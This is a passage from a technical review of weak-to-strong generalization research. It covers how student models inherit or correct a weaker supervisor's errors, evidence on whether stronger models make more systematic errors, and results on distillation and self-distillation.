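Disagreement is a poor guide if the student can't represent the correct answer. If the supervisor is perfect and A is 2, the student disagrees with the supervisor by 2, and all of that disagreement makes the student worse. When Charikar and colleagues had their stronger models supervise the weaker ones, the disagreement matched how much accuracy the student lost.

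Li and Cai constructed two cases in which the inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student's predictions are identical, and only the correct answers differ. The disagreement between student and supervisor is 1 in both cases, but the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other. We can't tell these cases apart using unlabelled data, however much we have. This problem gets worse as a supervisor approaches the ceiling, because A stays the same while there is less error left to filter out.

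Classification adds another complication. On a yes/no task, the student disagrees with its supervisor both when it corrects an error and when it introduces a new one, so

gain = disagreement − 2 × share of examples with a new error

Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate, and its student copies 40% of its errors and correctly answers 95% of the examples the supervisor labels correctly. The student corrects the supervisor on 18% of all examples and introduces new errors on 3.5%. The two disagree on 21.5% of examples, but the student's accuracy is only 14.5 points higher.

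Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Their result again requires the student's functions to form a convex set. When the set isn't convex, they analyse weighted averages of k strong models instead, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. The result concerns loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities, so a student can have a lower loss than its supervisor without being more accurate.

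### Experiments that change the errors but not the accuracy

In the linear-classifier experiment by Burns and colleagues, students gained little from supervisors that used a subset of the students' features, but a lot from equally accurate labels with random flips. The projection account explains the difference. A student can reproduce any error made by a supervisor that uses only some of the student's features, so e_out is zero. Errors from random flips are almost entirely e_out.

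The students' agreement with their supervisors supports this explanation. On a yes/no task, a student that copied none of its supervisor's errors would agree with it no more often than the supervisor was right. These students agreed substantially more often than that. They didn't agree every time, probably because they had limited data and light regularization.

In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The students were about as accurate as the original supervisor. They had removed the added noise and kept the supervisor's own errors. They improved on their labels by more than students trained without the flips did, but only because the flips had made the labels worse.

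The team then finetuned whole models on language tasks with several kinds of artificial labels. Each set started from the correct labels and had as many errors as a real weak supervisor's labels, but the researchers chose which examples to mislabel:

- random examples
- the examples with the longest prompts
- the examples with the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
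- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confident and correct.

PGR varied widely between these label sets, even though they were equally accurate. Errors that depend on prompt length are easy to learn, since the student only needs to reverse its answer when the prompt is long. Errors on the ceiling model's least confident examples resemble those of a supervisor that fails on hard questions. Errors on its most confident examples are closer to sabotage, because they contradict the student where its knowledge is most reliable. Real supervisors' errors are unlikely to follow such clean patterns.

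Copying was easiest when the supervisor's label was written into every prompt. The average PGR in that test was 0.002, instead of the usual 0.2 or so. Training with a loss that reinforces the student's own predictions raised the average only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Results varied widely by task, however, and the loss still helped considerably on several.

Burns and colleagues see this as a warning about human supervision. Their student models were fairly bad at predicting a smaller model's mistakes, but a highly capable AI system might be very good at predicting human judgements. If so, ordinary weak-to-strong experiments make the problem look easier than it is.

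### Why larger students can copy fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that, with the same supervisor, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did, especially on the examples it got wrong. This held even without early stopping. The projection formulas might suggest the opposite, that a larger model would copy more errors because it can represent more patterns.

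The formulas assume unlimited labels and complete training, but real students train on limited data, often in a single pass, so what they copy depends on which patterns they learn in that time. A large pretrained model probably already represents the task well, so it can fit the correct labels quickly, while its supervisor's mistakes may not follow any pattern it can easily learn.

### Why students often learn correct patterns first

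Students trained by a much weaker supervisor often improve early and then decline, and this decline depends on the kind of error in the labels. Burns and colleagues tracked how often students agreed with different kinds of labels during training. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

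*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple case in which a student learns the right answers first. Each example contains an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both, plus random noise. The hard pattern can be normal or inverted, and both forms indicate the same class. The supervisor is a linear model, which can't treat opposite patterns as equivalent, so it learns the easy pattern and does no better than chance when only the hard one is present. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both.

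The examples that contain both patterns make weak-to-strong generalization possible. The supervisor labels them correctly by using the easy pattern, and the student learns from them which label the hard pattern indicates. It can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern, even though half of their labels are wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough weak labels, the student at some point in training classifies every training example correctly, including the mislabelled ones.

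If training continues, the wrong labels start to dominate the updates. With the logistic loss that Oh and colleagues use, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to one minus the probability that the student gives to its label. If the student gives the true class a probability of 99% on every example, a correct label has an influence of 0.01 and a wrong label has an influence of 0.99, so one wrong label counts as much as 99 correct ones. As the student fits the wrong labels, it can begin to lose the hard pattern. Oh and colleagues observed this decline in simulations but didn't prove that it must happen.

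In the simulations, 30% of examples contained only the hard pattern, and the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. The outcome depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them but was only about as accurate as the supervisor on new examples.
- With 2,000 labels, it ended up more accurate than the supervisor on new examples.
- With 20,000 labels, it became almost perfect early in training, before it had fitted the wrong labels, and then got worse.

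They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them harder to recognize. They trained each student for 300 passes over its data. The gain was −1.4 points with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points with 1,000 and 0.7 points with 2,500. This fits the theory that more labels can eventually hurt a student that trains for too long. But the students' accuracy varied by 1.2 to 4 points between runs, and each number of labels had only five runs, so the pattern is not very reliable.

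Wu and colleagues connect the order of learning to the projection account. In their analysis of linear regression, the student first learns the directions in which its features vary most. The variance a direction needs before the student learns it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. The student inherits the supervisor's error in the directions it has learned and mostly filters it out in the others, so e_in in effect grows during training. For a given supervisor, the student does best if it learns the directions that matter for the task before those that contain most of the supervisor's errors.

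A student is more likely to learn the correct labels before the errors when most of the labels are correct and it already knows something about the task. But an error that depends on a prominent feature, such as prompt length, can be one of the first things the student learns.

### Language models trained on half-false text

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers when half of their training text is wrong. The experiments are only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong students, because they use no weak supervisor and train models from scratch. But they control the structure of the errors unusually closely.

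The main training sets contained 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. In one version, the incorrect solution contained a random error. In the other, it followed a false rule that was the same for every problem of that type, which Krestnikov calls a coherent error. The experiments used two measures of whether a model preferred the correct solution:

- Pair accuracy is how often the model finds the correct solution more probable, per token, than one incorrect solution.
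- The correct share is the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of that solution and all the incorrect ones that the error generator could have produced.

The measures can disagree because random errors take many forms. Suppose a problem has 12 possible incorrect solutions and the model can't predict which one appeared in the training text. If it only reproduces the training frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each incorrect one about 4%. It would always pass the pair test, although its correct share is 50% and it doesn't favor correct solutions beyond their frequency in the training text.

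The results for random errors look very different on the two measures:

| Model size (parameters) | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Measured by pair accuracy, models of every size appear to strongly favour the correct solution over random errors, but measured by correct share, only the largest model does, and much less strongly. With coherent errors, each problem has only one incorrect solution, so its probability isn't split among several. No model showed a preference for the correct solution in this case. The correct shares are slightly below 50%, mainly because the incorrect solutions were shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable.

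The low shares for small models with random errors are harder to interpret because small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training. In a related test with no false text, the correct share was 99.7% for the largest model but 64.1% for the smallest. The measure could therefore miss a weak preference in a small model.

Pair accuracy can rise without any change in preference. In another experiment, Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random. Pair accuracy in the smallest model rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at about 48%. An earlier version of the paper took the rise in pair accuracy as evidence that models filter out false systems with longer descriptions, but Krestnikov has since withdrawn that claim.

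Scattered errors can be useful in weak-to-strong training even if the student has no bias toward correct answers. When errors are spread across many possible answers, the correct answer can be the most common label even if most labels are wrong. A student that gives its most probable answer would then be more accurate than its labels. Krestnikov's largest model, always choosing the most probable next token, solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. This advantage disappears on yes/no tasks because each question has only one wrong answer.

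### A repeatable error that acts like noise

Krestnikov also varied how easily a model could predict which incorrect answer the training text would contain. The following results are for models with 474 million parameters, tested on new problems:

| How the incorrect answer was chosen | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a rule that uses one digit of the problem | 43.4% |
| By a rule that uses two digits | 49.2% |
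| By a rule that uses three digits | 48.8% |
| By a rule that uses every number in the problem | 54.8% |

The rule that used every number was deterministic, but models of every size tested failed to learn it, and it had almost the same effect as random choice. This is the clearest experimental example of a systematic error that acts like noise because the model can't learn it. The one-digit rule was easy to learn, and the share of correct answers fell below 50%.

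The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the rule that used every number drew on a wider range of incorrect answers than the digit rules did. A share below 50% doesn't mean the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one. Under the one-digit rule, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the incorrect answer the rule selected. The share may have fallen because the model became less confident in general.

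Students do not copy every consistent error. In one experiment, a single false rule changed the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. The largest of the original models gave the correct solution a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this rule was different.

Coherent errors became much more influential when they outnumbered correct solutions. Models preferred false solutions in 72% of pairs when those solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. A weak supervisor can create the same imbalance on one type of question even if its overall accuracy is high. For example, if it gets most negated questions wrong in the same way, the student can correct the error only by using its prior knowledge or what it learns from other questions.

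## Whether stronger supervisors make more systematic errors

A more accurate supervisor makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be systematic. For example, a supervisor with 60% accuracy might get 10% of examples wrong because of a consistent bias and 30% wrong for no consistent reason, while a supervisor with 90% accuracy might get 6% wrong because of bias and 4% for no consistent reason. Systematic errors would then fall from 10% to 6% of examples but rise from 25% to 60% of all errors.

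If this is typical, PGR should tend to fall as supervisors improve. A student that copied only the patterned errors would reach 90% accuracy under the first supervisor and 94% under the second. With a ceiling of 100%, its PGR would fall from 0.75 to 0.4.

Errors may become more systematic as supervisors get stronger. A model that has barely learned a task has little to base its answers on, so many of them depend on chance details of its training. A competent model gets the ordinary cases right and fails mainly where something it has learned misleads it, such as a rule of thumb that usually works. But "systematic" errors can mean errors that are repeatable, predictable or learnable by the student, and studies have measured different things.

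### Gender stereotypes in pronoun resolution

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, used Winogender to test how well language models of different sizes work out who a pronoun refers to. Winogender is a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "he" or "she" will need more time for a project, and the pronoun refers to the engineer in both sentences. A model that associates engineering with men may take "she" to mean the client.

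An error counted as gendered if the model got one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. It was stereotypical if the model failed on the sentence that goes against the occupation's usual gender. Within each family, larger models made fewer errors, including fewer gendered ones, but the composition of their errors changed:

| Model | Gendered share of all errors | Stereotypical share of gendered errors |
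|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 20% | 85% |
| DeBERTa large | 32% | 91% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 41% | 100% |
| RoBERTa base | 17% | 65% |
| RoBERTa large | 22% | 95% |
| T5 base | 16% | 56% |
| T5 large | 20% | 75% |
| T5 3B | 17% | 94% |

The gendered share of errors is hard to interpret. It can rise with accuracy even without any gender bias. If a model made errors independently on each sentence, at an error rate of e, the other sentence of the pair would be correct with probability 1 − e, so the gendered share would be 70% at an error rate of 30% and 90% at an error rate of 10%. The observed shares are much lower, which means that most errors affected both sentences of a pair. Those errors may have had patterns that the test could not detect. For example, a model that answered "yes" to every question would make no gendered errors, although all its errors would be predictable.

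The share of gendered errors that follow the stereotype is better evidence. If the errors were unrelated to gender, about half would follow it. T5 base was close to that, at 56%, but for the largest model in each family, almost all gendered errors followed the stereotype.

A second test suggests a reason. Tal and colleagues asked RoBERTa and T5 models to fill in the missing pronoun in sentences that stated only a person's occupation. On average, the larger models preferred the stereotypical pronoun more strongly. They had apparently learned the stereotype more thoroughly, while also getting better at sentences whose meaning contradicts it.

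### Mistakes that different models share

A mistake shared by two separately developed models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But counting how often models agree is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree on many questions by being right. Two studies from 2025 corrected for this in different ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It used results from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face with 349 models and Helm with 71. On Helm, when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

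They then used regression to separate the effect of accuracy from that of sharing a developer or, where known, an architecture. For models from different developers on Helm, the results imply that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure is about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures are 40%, 45% and 39%, in the same order. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes on both leaderboards, but on Hugging Face, the larger of the two, the effect was small and almost absent below average accuracy.

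Goel and colleagues kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. On ten-option questions, two models with 90% accuracy would agree 81% of the time by chance, and two with 50% accuracy would agree 28% of the time. If the first pair actually agrees on 87% of questions and the second on 50%, both pairs have a CAPA of 0.31. The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts as close to one that is 49% sure.

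Across 130 models, similarity as measured by CAPA rose with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The models were sorted into five groups by accuracy, and each was compared with models from other developers in its group. Similarity also rose with accuracy within each of the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

Neither correction rules out other explanations. CAPA's chance formula treats all questions as equally hard, so two models that fail on the same hard questions look similar even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty to check this, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones.

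Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions and good models give the true answer to all of them. Those questions make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model with a 40% error rate, but 20% for a model with a 10% error rate. Two accurate models would then seem to share mistakes on questions they both answered correctly.

Similar training data is another possible cause. Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers tune them on similar data. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the original models and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions.

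Some shared errors have little to do with knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examined which of 500 multiple-choice questions different models got right. The largest source of shared structure was a preference for certain answer letters. Little of the structure remained when the options were rotated and an answer counted as correct only if it was right in every position.

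Even if many strong models make the same mistake, a student may not be able to learn it from their labels. Suppose two models have the same wrong dates for ten historical battles. The dates are unrelated, so a student trained on five of them could not work out the other five. It might still repeat those errors if it had learned the same wrong dates in pretraining, but then the supervisor would not be the cause.

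### Whether a model repeats its own errors

Another approach is to ask one model the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. The "error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. If it is 0, the model makes the same errors every time.

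Suppose two models both have 90% accuracy on yes/no questions. One always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, so its variable share is 0. The other has a 90% chance of being right on each question, so its variable share is 0.9 when error is measured as squared distance. Both models' labels would be equally accurate, but only the first model would make the same errors if it labelled the questions again.

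The main comparison used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 questions from MMLU. Each model answered every question 30 times, with ten sets of example questions in the prompt and three random samples for each set. The researchers measured difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning, since accuracy was lower on questions that took more reasoning.

On easy questions, the variable share fell as models got larger, as the claim about stronger supervisors predicts. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at all levels of difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Results were similar for Gemma 3 models, but Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

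Part of the rise in variable share on hard questions could be a side effect of higher accuracy. If a model has the same probability p of being right on every yes/no question, its variable share equals p. The share then rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, even though the errors have no pattern at either accuracy. This effect works against the result on easy questions, which makes that result more convincing.

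Hard tasks can still produce very repeatable errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave image-reading models a path-following task whose answer was a sequence of eight colours. When a model got the same image wrong in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence 42–74% of the time, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, that could hardly happen by chance. The models included GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, so strong models can make repeatable errors. However, the paper compared runs of the same model, which does not show whether weaker models repeat their errors less.

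Developers can also change a supervisor's mix of errors without retraining it. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Averaging many answers therefore strengthens a supervisor and reliably increases the repeatable share of its remaining error.

These results apply best to supervisors that write out their reasoning and sample an answer. A finetuned classifier, the usual supervisor in weak-to-strong experiments, always gives the same probability for the same example, so by this measure all its error is repeatable, whether it is weak or strong. Finding out which errors came from chance variation in training requires training the classifier again.

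### Weak models with very regular errors

A weak model's errors can also be completely systematic. If it labels every example "yes" on a balanced yes/no task, it has 50% accuracy and all its errors follow one rule. A slightly better model might label one sentence as following from another whenever they share many words, or pick whichever answer is longer. A strong student could easily learn either rule. Stronger supervisors may replace these crude rules with subtler ones, which would make their errors harder for the student to learn.

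*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports that copies of a network with only 22,000 parameters made mostly the same errors when trained from different random starting points. The overlap between two copies' errors, meaning the number of examples both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, was 0.70. If errors were independent, an error rate of e would give an overlap of e/(2 − e), so chance alone would explain 0.70 only if the network got more than 80% of examples wrong.

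The overlap between this network and one with 4.7 million parameters was only 0.35. It would have been about 0.42 if the smaller network had also made all of the larger one's errors, so the larger network must have made some errors that the smaller one didn't. The high overlap in the smallest network shows that a weak model's errors can be repeatable, but not how repeatability changes with size.

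*CritICL* (2026) finds that models of different sizes from the same family have consistent types of failure. It hypothesizes that the models share tendencies because they have similar architectures and training data.

A barely trained supervisor can seem systematic or erratic depending on the format of its labels. Stopping training early has much the same effect as a strong penalty on large coefficients, because both keep the model's predictions close to where they started. An undertrained classifier might give every example a probability near 50%, so its probabilities would be consistently too uncertain. If researchers convert them to yes/no labels, however, tiny differences decide each label, and many could change after retraining.

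### Too little data or too little capacity

A supervisor can be weak because it had too few training examples or because it lacks the capacity to represent the task. Retraining it on a different sample would change many of the errors caused by too little data, but few of those caused by too little capacity.

Whether stronger supervisors make more repeatable errors depends on how they became stronger. Giving a model of fixed capacity more data reduces its variance but leaves most of its bias, so the repeatable share of its error rises. That share can fall if the model instead gets more capacity but no more data, because this reduces its bias. Hägele and colleagues found that bias fell faster than variance as model size increased in small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a function.

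This is a problem for the claim, because weak-to-strong experiments usually strengthen the supervisor by making it larger while keeping the number of correctly labelled examples fixed. In the pronoun results, stereotypical errors still became more prominent as models got larger. This is consistent with larger models having less bias overall, because stereotypes can account for a greater share of the bias that remains.

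The distinction between too little data and too little capacity is also less clear for pretrained models, because finetuning changes only part of what they know. Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of predictions changed when they finetuned models on a different random half of the correct labels. Their supervisors were 79% accurate on average. If retraining also changed 10% of the supervisors' predictions, with half of the changes correcting errors and half introducing them, it would replace about a quarter of a supervisor's errors with new ones. The other three quarters would recur.

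In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained as judges with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Sharing a starting model therefore made errors more similar, but changing the seed alone altered many of them.

The amount of finetuning data can have little effect on which errors a model makes. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, finetuned the same system with several seeds and amounts of data. The overlap in errors was 0.60 between runs with the same amount of data and 0.57 between runs with different amounts. The system got only 6.2% of the 1,000 test items right in some of the 12 runs and wrong in others. It was already very accurate, so the result may not hold for a supervisor that is short of data. But researchers can't assume that a supervisor's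 errors mostly vary from run to run just because it had few finetuning examples.

### Why variable errors are easier to correct

Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, shows why the cause of a supervisor's error matters to its student. In the simplest version, there is one coefficient to learn, with a true value of β. The supervisor's estimate is off by random noise with variance v, and the penalty multiplies the estimate by a factor k between 0 and 1. The average squared error in the coefficient is

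error = (1 − k)²β² + k²v

The first term is bias, because too much shrinkage makes the estimate consistently too small. The second is variance, which shrinkage reduces. The error is lowest when k = β²/(β² + v). A student that trains on unlimited labels from this supervisor, with a penalty of its own, can shrink the estimate further but can't reverse the shrinkage. If β and v are both 1, the results are as follows:

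| Supervisor's k | Bias term | Variance term | Supervisor error | Lowest student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The supervisors with k = 0.75 and k = 0.25 have the same error, but a student can improve only on the first because the second has removed too much of the signal. The student can even do better with the supervisor whose error is 1 than with the one whose error is 0.625.

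*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a similar result for many coefficients. The best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in its training labels, d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25. A student that uses ordinary ridge regression cannot outperform a supervisor whose penalty is at least as large as the best one.

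If the supervisor's penalty is too small, whether the student can outperform the supervisor depends on the number of weak labels. A student with more labels than features can always do so by choosing a suitably small penalty. A student with fewer labels than features loses some of the information in the supervisor's rule. It can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is far enough below the best value and the student's own penalty falls within a limited range.

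A student can improve on a supervisor trained on little data by correcting the variance in its labels, but only if the supervisor fitted its training data too closely. If its developers chose the best regularization penalty for the amount of data, the student needs some other advantage.

Better features can give the student an advantage over its supervisor. Moniri and Hassani also analyse a student whose pretraining has made it more sensitive to one direction in the input. If this direction is close enough to the one that determines the correct answer, the student can outperform even a supervisor whose penalty is ideal or too large. The advantage grows with the square of the correlation between the two directions.

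*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* studies how fast errors fall as the supervisor gets more correctly labelled data. It defines variance more narrowly, as the error that comes from noise in those labels. If variance dominates, the student's error can always fall faster than the supervisor's, sometimes much faster. Under one set of assumptions about the task, the supervisor's error stops falling, while the student's error falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the supervisor's dataset grows eightfold.

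If bias dominates the supervisor's error, the student can achieve a faster rate than the supervisor only if it has more random features, the target is smooth enough, and the penalties and the number of weak labels fall within certain ranges. With unlimited weak labels, the student can't achieve a faster rate, presumably because it learns the supervisor's bias too well.

As the dataset grows, no student's error can fall at a faster rate than that of an optimally tuned supervisor. Such a supervisor's bias and variance fall at the same rate if the model has enough features. Bias, the repeatable part of its error, then remains a roughly constant share of the total, so in theory greater accuracy alone doesn't make errors more systematic.

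These theorems are about regression, where shrinking a prediction changes its error gradually. In classification, shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the yes/no labels unchanged, so a student needs to correct the supervisor's rule in some other way. The theorems therefore don't predict how much a language model will gain from a particular supervisor.

### Where the claim holds

The evidence for the claim depends on how researchers define a systematic error:

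| Source | What counts as systematic | What happens as models get stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues | Gendered errors that follow the stereotype | They become a larger share of all errors in each family |
| Kim and colleagues | Two models giving the same wrong answer | It becomes more common, especially on Helm |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond chance, given the models' accuracies | It increases |
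| Hägele and colleagues | One model giving the same wrong answer repeatedly | The repeatable share rises on easy questions but stays level or falls on the hardest |

The evidence that stronger supervisors make more systematic errors is strongest for errors that come from widespread associations, such as gender stereotypes, and for mistakes that language models share on multiple-choice tests. A stronger supervisor's errors are not always more repeatable, because repeatability depends on the difficulty of the questions and on whether the supervisor improved through more data, more capacity or averaging.

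None of these measures shows whether a student would copy the errors. To test that, researchers could retrain supervisors of several strengths on different samples of correct labels and identify the errors each supervisor repeats every time. They could then train the same student on labels from one version of each supervisor and compare how often it copies recurring errors and one-off errors on new examples. For comparison, they could also train the student on equally accurate labels with random flips, and subtract the errors it makes anyway. If stronger supervisors make more systematic errors in the sense that matters for weak-to-strong training, the student should copy a larger share of their errors after this subtraction.

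## What a nearly equal supervisor can still teach

A near-peer supervisor often produces the most accurate student and the smallest gain, because there is so little distance left to the ceiling.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, observed this pattern on maths problems. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and learns to bring its probability for each token closer to the supervisor's. The supervisors were Qwen2.5 models that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning. A student with 7 billion parameters achieved the following results:

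| Supervisor size (parameters) | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 39.8% | 72.7% | 32.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.6% | 77.5% | 13.9 |
| 3 billion | 73.6% | 80.3% | 6.7 |

At all five model sizes, a student with a supervisor of its own size finished within half a point of that supervisor. The students' scores are probably slightly too high, because each is the best score reached during a single training run.

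A supervisor that is closer to the student in accuracy does not always teach it more. Bao and colleagues also used an early checkpoint of the 3-billion-parameter supervisor, which scored 66.0%. This checkpoint was larger and more accurate than the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, but its student reached only 73.8%, while the smaller supervisor's student reached 77.5%. One reason this can happen, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), is that a supervisor with higher scores may offer nothing that the student hasn't already learned.

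Shared errors limit the gain further. If the supervisor and student fail on the same questions, the supervisor's labels reinforce the student's mistakes. Stronger models tend to have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common.

A supervisor nearly as strong as the student may still know things the student doesn't. Goel and colleagues found that students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Part of that figure is probably chance, since finetuning a model again on different examples changed about 10% of its predictions in the same study. But they estimate that a student combining everything the two models knew would score 89.2%, 2.9 points above the ceiling.

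### When the student exceeds, matches or falls below its supervisor

Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is w. The student corrects a fraction r of the supervisor's errors and gets a fraction q of the supervisor's correct answers wrong. Then

gain = r(1 − w) − qw

As the supervisor improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. With r = 40% and q = 3%, the results are as follows:

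| Supervisor accuracy | Points from corrected errors | Points lost to new errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.0 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

To match its supervisor's accuracy, a student has to correct errors at 1.5 times the rate at which it introduces them if the supervisor is 60% accurate, and at 19 times that rate if the supervisor is 95% accurate. A real student would probably do worse than this table suggests under the strongest supervisors, because it would share more of their errors and correct a smaller fraction.

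A student is most likely to slightly outperform a nearly equal supervisor if many of the supervisor's errors are random, or if the student has better features for the task. The student also needs enough labels to average out the random errors, without training for so long that it learns the systematic ones.

The two models should end up equal if the student can reproduce the supervisor's predictions and has enough data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) trained students on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. With enough data, the loss of students larger than their supervisor rose again until it matched the supervisor's.

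Students fall below their supervisors when they add more errors than they remove. This can happen if they have too few labels, can't represent some of what the supervisor has learned, or train for too long. On HellaSwag, where Llama3-8B's ceiling was no higher than its supervisor's accuracy, the naively finetuned student finished 2.8 points below the supervisor.

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-XL on labels from the smaller GPT-2-Base. The task was to identify which of two replies people preferred as less harmful. The supervisor scored 90.95%, and the student dropped below that after enough passes over the data. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the weak labels. However, a student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have matched its score, so GPT-2-XL must also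 have made errors that the supervisor didn't, perhaps because it memorized some of its 4,000 training labels.

### Retraining a student on its own labels

EleutherAI tested the limiting case, where the supervisor and student are the same model. The team trained Llama 3 8B on the weak labels, used it to relabel its training examples, and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They then repeated the process once. The retrained copies did not consistently outperform the original student across the 21 datasets.

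There were good reasons to expect an improvement. A second copy that exactly reproduced the first would be no worse, and starting again from the pretrained model might keep the student closer to its pretrained knowledge. But EleutherAI also pointed out that after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever pattern is easiest for it to learn, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

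Retraining a model on its own predictions, known as self-distillation, does help in other experiments, especially when the original labels contain random errors. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) trained students on a weighted combination of the first model's predictions and the original labels. When 30% or 50% of the labels were corrupted, the best weight on the predictions was above 1, which makes the weight on the original labels negative.

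Retraining can average away random errors. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct, and a model's probability for each training example gives 60% weight to that example's own label and 40% to the average label of similar examples. For a mislabelled example, the first model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so it gets the example wrong. A second model trained on these probabilities gives the correct answer 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.51, so it gets the example right. If the labels on all the similar examples had been wrong too, retraining would have changed nothing.

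This agrees with *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024), which finds that more rounds of retraining can help a model tolerate more label corruption. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that a model trained on noisy labels can improve by retraining on its own predictions, even when these are definite answers rather than probabilities.

Self-distillation can also act as regularization, as the title of *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) indicates. In the ridge regression example with one coefficient and both β and v equal to 1, suppose the first model multiplies its estimate by 0.75, which gives an error of 0.625. Each round of retraining with the same penalty multiplies the estimate by 0.75 again. The error falls to 0.51 in the second and third models, then rises to 0.57 in the fourth and 0.64 in the fifth.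 Retraining therefore helps a model that had too little regularization, until the shrinkage removes too much of the signal.

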